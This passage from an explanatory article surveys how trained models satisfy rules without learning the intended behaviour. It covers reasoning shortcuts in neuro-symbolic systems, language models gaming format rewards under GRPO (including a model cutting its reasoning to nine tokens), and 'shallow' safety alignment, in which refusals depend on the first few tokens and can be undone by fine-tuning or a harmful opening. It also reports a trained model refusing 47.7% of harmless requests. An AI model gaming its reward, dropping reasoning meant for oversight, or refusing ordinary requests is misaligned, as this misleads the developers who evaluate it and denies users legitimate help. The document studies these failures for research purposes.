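Semantic Loss rewards a network for putting probability on outputs that obey the rule. The network trained with it obeyed the rule perfectly by making the premise false every time. Its overall accuracy fell by 12 points, perhaps because a network that learns not to label rotated sixes as nines also misses some real nines. Li and colleagues' method may have failed because training was shorter, with 10,000 examples and five passes, but it evidently doesn't work under all conditions.

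MatLP is Takemura and Inoue's own method. It writes the rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for one specific statement, such as "this picture is a 6", so a broken rule produces a gradient directly on the statements responsible. With MatLP, the network learned to recognize most of the sixes, but it failed to classify 77.7% of rotated sixes as nines, far more than without the rule. It had apparently learned both the conclusion and the shortcut of making the premise false. With DeepStochLog, an older system based on probabilistic grammars, the network learned more sixes and the premise was hardly affected.

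Takemura and Inoue credit the direct link between outputs and statements for their result. But NeurASP, a system with the same kind of link, recognised no sixes, so they conclude that how a system optimizes also matters. MatLP was less reliable when the roles of the two digits were reversed, recognising 65.6% of the nines.

### Wrong concepts that obey every rule

A network can also satisfy a rule by making both its premise and its conclusion true, yet link the rule's terms to the wrong things. This happens in *neuro-symbolic* systems, where a neural network identifies concepts in a picture and a logical program works out the answer from them, but training usually checks only the answer.

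*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato et al., 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". A network that labels pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But an ambulance that uses the same network and is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency will not stop for pedestrians then. The paper calls such solutions *reasoning shortcuts*.

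Designers can count these solutions before training, if they assume that the network gives every picture of the same thing the same label. Let α be a way of relabelling the true concepts g, and let β be the logical program that turns concepts into an answer. The number of solutions is the number of relabellings α for which:

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data

One of these is the intended solution, in which every concept keeps its proper label. All the others are reasoning shortcuts.

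Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, work through a small case with the digits 0 to 3. The only rules are that the labels for 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that the labels for 1 and 2 also add up to 3. If each digit must get a different label, there are eight solutions:

- The pair of labels {0, 3} can go to the digits 0 and 3 or to the digits 1 and 2, which gives two choices.
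- Each pair of digits can take its two labels in either order, which gives 2 × 2 choices.

Telling the network which pictures show a 1 also determines the label for 2, and leaves two solutions. Takemura and colleagues prove that checking that no two labels can be swapped isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three labels are arranged in a circle and the rules specify only that each is one step after the last. Swapping two of them breaks a rule, but moving all three along by one step still satisfies every rule.

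### Ambiguity instead of cheapness

More data doesn't necessarily prevent shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained systems to tell whether three bits (zeros or ones) contain an odd or even number of ones, using all eight possible inputs. Four inputs are odd and four are even, so the network can relabel each input as any of the four with the same answer and still be correct. This allows 4⁸ = 65,536 solutions, and all but one are shortcuts. The researchers trained three kinds of system until they had 30 accurate models of each, and all 90 had learned a shortcut.

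In this example, the shortcuts are no easier to reach than the intended solution, in which each bit keeps its value. But a procedure that picked a solution at random would almost never find the intended one. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described, and it can occur even when all solutions are equally easy to reach. With the rule about sixes, by contrast, the gradient can push the model toward the vacuous solutions.

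Ease of learning may still play a part in some cases. On real driving scenes, Marconato and colleagues found that a system called DeepProbLog sometimes merged all the situations that called for one action into a single combination of concepts. Learning one combination per action is presumably easier than learning to distinguish the situations, although the researchers didn't measure this.

Restricting the network can remove most of the ambiguity. If the same small network has to process each of the three bits separately, it can only keep every bit, flip every bit, or always output 0 or 1. Of these, only keeping every bit always gives the right answer. When Marconato and colleagues made their systems handle each concept separately, the share of models with shortcuts fell from 100% to 0%. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, it fell from between 83% and 100% to 0%.

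This was not enough when the training data covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. Semantic Loss then scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits. Requiring the network to reconstruct each picture from its concepts didn't help by itself, because this stops the network from giving two digits the same label but not from swapping their labels. When the network was also given the correct labels for some digits and penalized for using any label too rarely, the score on digits rose to 96.2 for DeepProbLog, but only to 47.2 for Semantic Loss.

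Adding a second task can help with less work than labeling the concepts. Systems that learned only to add digits scored about 0 on the digits, but those that had to give both the sum and the product scored at least 98.3. Together, the sum and product determine the two numbers except for their order.

For driving, concept labels seem hard to avoid. Adding them lowered DeepProbLog's score on choosing actions from 71.4 to 68.2 but raised its score on 21 concepts, such as whether the road was clear, from 39.4 to 60.5. A designer who looked only at the action scores would have chosen the model with the worse concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports significant improvements on the same driving data with very few labels. Its *prototypical* networks compare each input with typical examples of a concept, which greatly reduces the number of shortcuts if pictures of the same concept form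 clear clusters.

### Checking the rules before training

Takemura and colleagues turn the count into a practical check by giving the rules to a logic solver, which searches for a second labelling that obeys them. If it finds one, a repair procedure adds rules until only the intended labelling remains. With k wrong labellings, this takes at most k rounds.

Searching for shortcuts can be slow for large problems, because deciding whether any exist is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Counting them is harder still. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, covers an impossibility result about putting a limit on the risk of such shortcuts.

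Takemura and Inoue's experiments show how far a count can guide a designer. They trained systems on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two fix the labels for 0 and 1. The other digits can have the labels 2, 3 and 4, as intended, but 3, 2 and 3 also work, and so do 4, 1 and 2. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 removes both shortcuts. The table gives the share of digits that each system then labelled correctly:

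| System | 4 sums, 3 solutions | 5 sums, 1 solution | 7 sums, 1 solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| MatLP | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

NeurASP improved as soon as the shortcuts were gone. MatLP improved only after two more sums, although the fifth had already removed the shortcuts. The other two systems hardly improved, so their errors can't be shortcuts of the kind the formula counts. The formula counts the wrong solutions that the rules allow, but it doesn't predict which solution training will reach.

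## Format rewards: correct tags without better answers

Developers also give language models rules about the layout of an answer, which a model can follow without knowing the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program has to find the final answer in a long text before it can check it. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, therefore combined two equally weighted rewards (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The *accuracy reward* was for a correct final answer, which in mathematics had to be in a set form, such as inside a box, so that the program could check it reliably. The *format reward* was for enclosing the reasoning between opening and closing tags.

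The tags are supposed to contain reasoning that leads to the answer, but the program checks only that the tags are present. Writing them takes a few tokens, while solving a hard problem can take thousands, and the model may not be able to solve it at all. A fixed rule can reliably detect the tags but can't evaluate the text between them. DeepSeek used fixed rules because it had found that neural networks used as judges were prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

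### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

GRPO, the method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average, is short for *group relative policy optimization*. DeepSeek researchers introduced it in 2024. The full version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer i with reward r_i an *advantage*, A_i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

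The larger an answer's advantage, the more training reinforces it, and a negative advantage makes the answer less likely. Older methods train a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an answer gets the same advantage. So if an answer earns its reward only for its tags, training also reinforces the faulty reasoning between them.

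### A bonus of 0.1 with the weight of 1

Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard problem, but three have correct tags and each earn a bonus of 0.1. The mean reward is 0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.0484, so the three tagged answers have an advantage of +1.29 and the other five have −0.77. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages, because the mean and standard deviation would also be ten times as large.

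In general, if a share p of the group earns a bonus b and the rest earn nothing, the advantages are:

- with tags, √((1 − p) / p)
- without tags, −√(p / (1 − p))

The size of the bonus cancels out. These figures use the definition of standard deviation in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the number of answers. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects the result. Dividing by one less than the number of answers gives +1.21 and −0.72, which are also the same for a bonus of any size. Developers often add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters only if the bonus is about as small.

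If one of the three tagged answers is right and earns 1.1, its advantage is +2.63, while the two wrong answers with tags have −0.18 and the five without tags have −0.46. Tags now raise a wrong answer's advantage by only 0.28, compared with 2.07 when no answer was right. A small bonus for tags therefore has the most effect when the model has found no right answer.

Without the bonus, all eight rewards in the first group would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) describes this lack of guidance on hard problems as a weakness of training on accuracy alone. The format bonus provides guidance only about tags. Its effect ends once all eight answers have them, because the rewards are then equal again.

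### Hard problems with easy layouts

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive a more general condition. Let the reward be α for a right answer, β for a wrong answer in the correct layout, and γ for anything else. They assume that a right answer always has the correct layout. Training then pulls the model's reasoning in two directions, with these strengths:

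- towards reasoning that leads to a right answer, (α − β) × P(right)
- towards reasoning that leads to the correct layout, (β − γ) × P(layout)

P(right) and P(layout) are the model's current chances of producing a right answer and a correct layout. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when α > β > γ, the model will tend to hack the reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to lay out correctly.

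With a bonus of 0.1, α is 1.1, β is 0.1 and γ is 0. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and gets the layout right 90% of the time, the pull towards right answers is 0.01 and the pull towards layout is 0.09. At a success rate of 50%, the pull towards right answers would be 0.5, more than five times the pull towards layout.

Only the differences between the rewards matter, so making β negative, which means a wrong answer always loses points, does not by itself solve the problem. Subtracting 0.5 from all three rewards makes β equal to −0.4 and leaves both pulls unchanged.

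The formula describes training without division by the standard deviation, where cutting the bonus to 0.01 would make the incentive for correct formatting ten times weaker. The cut helps much less on hard problems under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. At a success rate of 1%, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. Rewards in those groups differ only by the bonus, so the division cancels out its size.

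Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that divides each part of the reward by the model's current chance of earning it. In the example, this makes the pulls 1 and 0.1, however hard the problem is. But the training program has to estimate these chances from the sampled answers, and if none of those answers is right, there is no accuracy reward to scale up.

### Training on layout alone

A small open experiment from June 2026 shows what can happen when only layout earns a reward. The researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion weights, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. The prompt asked the model to work step by step and put its final answer in tags. Each run used GRPO on 100 problems, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The researcher measured accuracy from the last number in each answer.

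There was one run for each of three rewards. The second accepted the right number anywhere in the text, and the third gave accuracy, measured in this lenient way, a weight of 0.7 and format a weight of 0.3:

| Reward | Correct format, before | Correct format, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% | 100% | 22.8% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy only | 39.0% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 33.5% |
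| Both | 39.0% | 83.8% | 25.8% | 32.5% |

Most of the accuracy loss in the format-only run came early. By step 20, format compliance had reached 97% and accuracy had fallen to 6.0%. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, which left little training signal and no incentive to recover the lost accuracy. The token limit may have contributed, because an answer that runs too long never reaches its closing tag, so a reward for tags alone would favour short answers.

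The third run matters more for ordinary practice, since developers normally reward accuracy as well. Adding the format reward lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and the layout stayed intact. The researcher had expected the easier reward to prevent improvement on the other, but both scores improved. The experiment used a very small model and only one run of each kind, so it can't establish how often either outcome occurs.

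### When the parser is at fault

The program that extracts the final answer, called a *parser*, can make a difference in layout look like a difference in ability. The researcher compared three parsers on 500 answers, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer the model had really given. By that standard, 140 of the 500 were right:

| Parser | Right answers missed | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
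| Right number anywhere in the text | 5 of 140 | 57 of 360 |
| Last number in the text | 12 of 140 | 5 of 360 |
| Number inside the answer tags | 96 of 140 | 2 of 360 |

The last-number parser was reliable on these 500 answers and should also work on correctly tagged ones, so a parser mismatch is unlikely to explain the fall to 2.5%. However, the 500 answers came from an untrained model and had mixed layouts.

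When a parser accepts only tagged answers, a model can seem to improve just by learning to use the tags. In another run, the accuracy reward required the right number inside the tags. Measured accuracy rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of answers with correct tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. If tagged answers had stayed as accurate as before, the increase in tag use alone would have raised the score to 21.3%. About two-thirds of the apparent improvement could therefore come from formatting. On 50 separate problems judged by Claude, the trained model got 24 right and the untrained model got 23.

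A format mismatch also complicates a result in *RLAR*. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of tasks with several kinds of reward. The instructions asked for four hash signs before each GSM8K answer and a box around each answer in MATH, a harder problem set. In three runs where the reward came from a neural network, the trained models used the box for both, and their GSM8K scores fell from 32.0% to zero.

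Feng and colleagues call this format hacking because the reward networks did not account for the instruction about layout. The models failed to follow that instruction, and the parser probably couldn't find their answers, so the zeros don't show that they had become worse at arithmetic. Their scores on MATH rose from 19.8% to 35.8%, 67.0% and 72.6%, and a model that can solve most of those problems should manage many grade-school ones. Layout errors may also have lowered the original score of 32.0%, since training with a rule-based reward raised it to 95.3%.

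More flexible parsing can settle such cases. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), accepting answers outside the expected tags raised one trained model's GSM8K accuracy by 9.2 percentage points, but raised that of five others by only 1.2 to 2.0 points.

### Nine tokens that earn full reward

A model can also drop its reasoning and still answer well. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that was rewarded for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. After about 23,000 training steps, its answers became very long and its rewards fell sharply. The answers then shrank to nine tokens, just enough to satisfy the format and give a choice, and the rewards recovered to about their earlier level.

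The paper calls this a clear case of reward hacking, which it is if the designer wanted the reasoning itself, for example so that people could examine it. A designer who wanted only good predictions lost little and saved a lot of computation. The likely cause of the shorter answers is that reasoning did not increase the reward. The problem of groups without a right answer doesn't explain this case, because guessing between two ideas succeeds half the time.

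### The case for rewarding format

The table of parsers shows why developers want a fixed layout. The parser that required tags accepted almost no wrong answers, but it rejected more than two-thirds of the right ones because they lacked tags. Once a model uses the tags reliably, a simple program can give the accuracy reward with few errors of either kind.

A format reward can help a model reach that point sooner. Until the tags appear, a strict parser gives no credit even for a correct solution, and a model that rarely solves the problem already gets few useful comparisons. The format-only run showed that layout is quick to learn. It is less clear whether learning the layout sooner also speeds up learning to solve problems. The run with both rewards ended no more accurate than the run without a format reward, but the latter's lenient parser could already read untagged answers.

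In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in ten languages and found another benefit of format rewards. Without one, the models often skipped steps, repeated themselves or added irrelevant text. These problems were worst in languages with little training data, such as Thai and Swahili, and in the smallest model.

### Guards against empty reasoning

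Wu and colleagues give the format reward only if the reasoning section has at least 100 characters. This stops a model from going straight to the answer, as in the nine-token case, but 100 characters is about twenty words, which need not be useful. Their experiments removed the format reward as a whole, so they don't show how much the minimum helped. Stronger rewards for quantity have the same weakness. One reward function in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* gave 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not the answer was correct, and the paper identifies it as an obvious target for padding.

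Other guards change how the format reward combines with the accuracy reward. The table applies them to the two groups of eight described earlier, with tags on three answers in each:

| Design | Wrong answer with tags, none right | Wrong answer with tags, one right | The right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, bonus of 0.1 | +1.29 | −0.18 | +2.63 |
| GRPO, bonus of 1 | +1.29 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
| Bonus of 0.1, no division by the standard deviation | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
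| Each reward normalized separately | +1.29 | +0.91 | +3.94 |
| Bonus only for right answers | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |
| No format reward | 0 | −0.38 | +2.65 |

Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, limit the format bonus to 0.75, below the accuracy reward of 1, so that correctness takes priority. Under ordinary GRPO, this cap has no effect in a group with no correct answers, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards cancels out the size of the bonus. Kazakov and Javat don't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller bonus always has a smaller effect.

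The reward function also subtracts 0.6 if the reasoning section is empty. The closing tag and the presence of an answer add 0.375 each, so an empty section followed by a wrong answer still scores 0.15. A single word between the tags would avoid the penalty and raise the score to 0.75.

*Separate normalization.* *GDPO* (2026) computes an advantage for each reward separately, adds them, and then rescales the result over the whole batch, a step the table omits. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposes a similar method because an easily earned format reward can outweigh the accuracy reward. *GDPO* reports better results for both format and correctness when models learn to use tools. But with equal weights, normalizing separately cancels the effect of keeping the format bonus small, even when one answer is right, so a wrong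 answer with tags gets a clearly positive advantage. The method addresses a different problem, that adding the rewards first can hide which one an answer earned.

A format bonus could be given only for right answers. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, do this with an efficiency bonus. Their model reasons in rounds, and they multiply a reward for using fewer rounds by the accuracy reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing. Applied to format, this would make β equal to γ in Zhou and colleagues' terms and remove the incentive to follow the format for its own sake. The drawback is that the model would again learn nothing from a group without a right answer.

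Yan and colleagues use no format reward. They first teach the model their layout by fine-tuning it on examples, then reward only accuracy and efficiency. During training, they also end an attempt as soon as the model breaks the layout. The June 2026 experiment had no such fine-tuning, and its results depended on the parser. When the accuracy reward required the answer to be inside the tags, the share of answers with correct tags more than doubled, to 89.0%, without a separate format reward. When the right number could appear anywhere, that share fell to 6.2%.

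## Safety fine-tuning: refusals that rest on the first few tokens

When a chat model refuses a harmful request, it nearly always opens with a stock phrase, and training a model to refuse may teach it little more than that phrase.

A language model writes its response one token at a time. At each step, it takes the request and everything written so far and gives every possible next token a probability. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y to a request x is therefore a product:

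P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A *base model* has only learned to predict text and often answers harmful requests, so developers fine-tune it to refuse them. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates example refusals. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), it writes its own responses, and a second model trained on people's judgements scores them. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses without a scoring model, making the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

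Safety fine-tuning is meant to keep the whole response safe, however it begins. Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer 90% of the time and always finishes what it starts. If fine-tuning lowers that rate to 2%, complete harmful answers also fall to 2%, even though the model still finishes every one it starts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this *shallow safety alignment* and argue that current training methods produce it.

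### What the opening words can do alone

Qi and colleagues tested how much an opening phrase affects whether a model refuses. They gave 330 harmful instructions to the base versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, neither of which had received any safety training, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time and Gemma-7B 85.4%. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

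The fine-tuned chat versions of both models opened with one of a few such phrases in more than 96% of their responses. To see where fine-tuning had changed the models, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the chat and base versions at each token. For distributions P and Q over the next token, it is:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) × ln(P(i) / Q(i))

Suppose there are only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. The base model gives them 10% and 90%, and the chat model 98% and 2%:

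0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.10) + 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.90) ≈ 2.16

At a later token, the base model might give two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the chat model 65% and 35%. The divergence is about 0.005, so fine-tuning has hardly changed them.

Qi and colleagues computed this divergence along a fixed set of harmful answers, so that both versions of a model were continuing the same text. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Chat training also teaches a model to hold a conversation, so the figures include changes unrelated to safety. The low values later in the response are therefore stronger evidence that safety training changed little there, because they include everything fine-tuning changed. These refusals are fragile because if a response starts badly, fine-tuning has done little to the later tokens that would turn it back into a refusal.

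### Teaching recovery, or guarding the opening

Qi and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to train the model on *recovery examples*, in which a response begins with harmful content and then switches to a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. The target was an ordinary refusal half the time, and otherwise a refusal that followed 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's other behaviour, they also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier responses.

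The divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. In tests of whether the model recovered from a bad start, the share of harmful responses fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. These tests closely resemble the training examples, so a large improvement is not surprising. In four other robustness tests, which resembled the training examples less, the share fell from 36.5–84.3% to 1.0–19.0%. The model's win rate against an older model, a measure of general helpfulness, fell slightly from 51.8% to 49.5%.

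The other remedy leaves the refusals shallow and protects the tokens they depend on. Customers often fine-tune a chat model for their own tasks, and this can weaken its refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues changed the training loss so that each token's gradient has the weight:

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the new model's probability of producing the training token divided by the original chat model's. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. If the token becomes ten times as likely, w falls to 0.02 when β is 2, but only to 0.89 when β is 0.1. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training could change the probabilities of the first five tokens only a little.

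The original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 1.5% of the test requests. After fine-tuning on three harmless tasks, the results were:

| Task | Harmful responses, ordinary loss | Harmful responses, guarded opening | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, guarded opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
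| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Gemma needed much less protection, because its rate never rose above 2.9% on these tasks even with the ordinary loss. For Llama, restricting five tokens prevented most of the damage, which is further evidence that its refusals depended on those tokens.

### Why later tokens learn so little

Qi and colleagues' explanation is that nothing in the training addresses how far into a response the safety behavior extends. People who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful text. In RLHF, the model is scored on responses it wrote itself, so once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. If one response in a thousand opens harmfully, a group of eight contains such a response less than 1% of the time. Learning to recover would then raise the average score by at most a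 tenth of a percentage point.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, look instead at how gradients depend on a token's position. They propose two mechanisms:

- Later tokens depend on a longer context, so their training signal has to pass through more computation and becomes diluted.
- Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters that affect them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while a later token contributes little beyond its own term.

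The arguments for both are informal. The one about early tokens has a gap, because it isn't clear why the extra terms, which reward better predictions later in the response, should change the opening words most.

Their main evidence comes from the models' outputs. On harmful requests, the KL divergence between a Llama chat model and its base model fell from about 1.8 at the start of the response to about 0.5 later. They also counted *base-favored tokens*, which the base model rates as more probable than the chat model does, and treated them as signs of unfinished training. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words.

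But probabilities add up to 1, so making some tokens more likely must make others less likely. If fine-tuning lowers "Sure" from 90% to 2%, "Sure" becomes a base-favored token because the training worked. The count was also higher at the start of the response, where training had changed the model most. The count seems to measure how much the two models differ, not how much is left to learn.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues mathematically that a model learns little from a token it already predicted with high probability. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the correct token's raw score has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The magnitude is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 2%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. The first words of a refusal are unlikely under a base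 model, but the rest may not be.

They call a base model *autoregressively consistent* if, after some position in the response, it gives each next token of the training text a probability above 1 − ε, however small ε is. Their argument then has three steps:

1. At those late positions, the gradient of the model's probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the raw scores change with the weights.
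2. The gradients of supervised fine-tuning and DPO therefore come mainly from the early tokens.
3. A small update leaves the late probabilities nearly unchanged, so the next update is also concentrated on the early tokens, and so on.

The last step of the argument requires the updates to be small, given how many there are. The theorem limits how much √ε can grow with each update. Suppose √ε starts at 0.1, meaning the model assigns 99% probability to each late token, and grows by 0.001 per update. After 100 updates, that probability is still at least 96%. After several hundred more, the bound guarantees little, so the theorem is useful mainly for fairly light fine-tuning.

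To test the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and measured the probability that two base Llama models gave each next token. In both kinds of response, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. Lyu and colleagues consider this high for ordinary language, where the same thing can be said in many ways, and describe it as support for a "soft" version of their assumption.

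But at 0.5, the bound in the first step is C, which rules out nothing. An average of 0.5 may still come from many nearly certain tokens and a few uncertain ones, and the certain ones would contribute almost no gradient. The measurements fit the general idea, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to these models.

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) derives this concentration from the training objective. If the first few tokens settle whether a response will be harmful, later tokens can't change the outcome, so they receive no gradient from it. Young defines the *harm information* of a position as its influence on whether the response is harmful, and proves that the KL divergence at the end of training follows this quantity. Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well the optimizer works. Young proposes adding a penalty for failing to recover,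 which creates a gradient at every position and gives a theoretical reason why recovery examples help.

These explanations all imply that more training of the usual kind won't reach the later tokens, but they differ on what would. If Bach and colleagues are right, position itself causes the difficulty, which should then affect any long response, including a mathematical solution. If Lyu and colleagues are right, the difficulty should ease when the later text is hard to predict. If Young is right, it should ease when the later text can still change the verdict. The explanations are compatible, and none of these groups ran an experiment that separates them.

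### Training beyond the opening

Lyu and colleagues conclude that a model should learn to recover anywhere in a response, and they were able to predict a weakness that early recovery examples would leave. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further in three ways and measured how often it failed to return to a safe response:

| Further training | Failures near the start | Failures at later points |
|---|---|---|
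| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recovery near the start | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recovery throughout the response | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Each range covers four levels of difficulty. Adding more examples of ordinary refusals still left high failure rates, as expected under all the explanations. Recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues helped most near the start of the response, where the model had practised recovering, and only partly elsewhere. Training that covered the whole response used the situations in which the current model was most likely to continue harmfully, so the examples changed as the model learned.

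Bach and colleagues penalise the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the chat model, in harmful contexts only. A second term teaches the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the difference between the two, while preserving general ability. On a test of recovery, the share of harmful responses changed as follows:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
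| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Scores on five general tests barely changed. On Llama-2, the only model with a reported comparison to Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, those examples had already reduced the rate to 0.8%, so the more complicated method added little. On Qwen-2.5, the method left slightly more than half of the failures uncorrected.

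The order of training examples may also matter. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a method that introduces examples in stages. It measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Averaged over three models, suppression at token positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with the staged method.

That result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Young's conclusion. DPO may be a partial exception because its rejected responses are harmful throughout, so the model can learn about later tokens. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal never generates those later harmful tokens.

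Depth measured this way is only a proxy for safety, because penalising the punctuation the base model uses most, everywhere in the response, would raise the KL divergence without making any response safer. Bach and colleagues also applied a penalty while the model was running, without any training, and the divergence rose from between 0.5 and 1.8 to between 6 and 10. Harmful responses fell from 47.5% to 0.2% on a mild version of the recovery test, but the rise in divergence alone would not have shown this.

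### Reasoning before refusing

Two papers from late 2026 examine models that write out an assessment of a request before answering it. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models with four rewards, scored by another language model. It rewarded them for assessing the request's safety in their reasoning, keeping harmful material out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two agree, and giving a useful answer.

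The trained model's KL divergence from the base model stayed high throughout responses to harmful requests but low on general tasks. This is the opposite of the usual pattern. Both Lyu and colleagues' explanation and Young's can account for it, because reasoning about a particular request is harder to predict than a stock apology, and with these rewards the later text still affects the score. An explanation based on position alone would fit the result less well. Sun and colleagues plotted the result but did not test why it occurs.

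Their comparison with simpler rewards also shows what a model can leave out when the check covers only the final verdict. GRPO and an older method, PPO, each used a single reward for a safe response. A separate benchmark then scored the answers and the reasoning behind them:

| Training of a 7-billion-weight model | Safe answers | Safe reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 24.6% |
| GRPO, single reward | 98.8% | 27.3% |
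| PPO, single reward | 97.4% | 46.0% |
| Four rewards | 98.9% | 77.9% |

With GRPO, nearly all answers became safe, but the reasoning hardly improved. In a model twice as large, PPO raised safe answers from 85.1% to 98.3% but lowered safe reasoning from 38.4% to 12.3%. Training with the four rewards, which measured reasoning directly, did much better on reasoning.

They also made the 7-billion-parameter model too cautious. It refused 47.7% of harmless requests on tests designed to provoke false refusals, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless requests to the training data reduced the rate to 22.3%.

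In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that a short stretch of text will determine the rest, and try to improve the decision made in that stretch. At each turn, their model writes one line about the user's intent and one line deciding whether to comply or refuse, then replies. A simple program computes the reward by comparing the decision with a label for whether the conversation was harmful.

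The researchers had to close two shortcuts of the kind seen with format rewards. A model could have earned full reward by writing "refuse" and nothing else, so they also required a reply. When they limited only the total length of a conversation, the model learned to write long replies to the easy early turns and reach the limit before the difficult ones, so they limited each reply separately.

Averaged over five sets of conversations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of safe responses rose from 59.9% to 66.3% with only the new instructions, and to 90.4% after training. False refusals on one test rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. In a related version of the system, removing the decision line did more damage than removing the assessment.

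Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with an untrained one that had the same instructions. The KL divergence between the two was spread over many tokens, peaked near where the decision normally appears, and then faded. They conclude that training acts on the whole deliberation. But they measured the divergence along replies from the original model, which contain no assessment or decision, so it can be matched to those stages only by token position.

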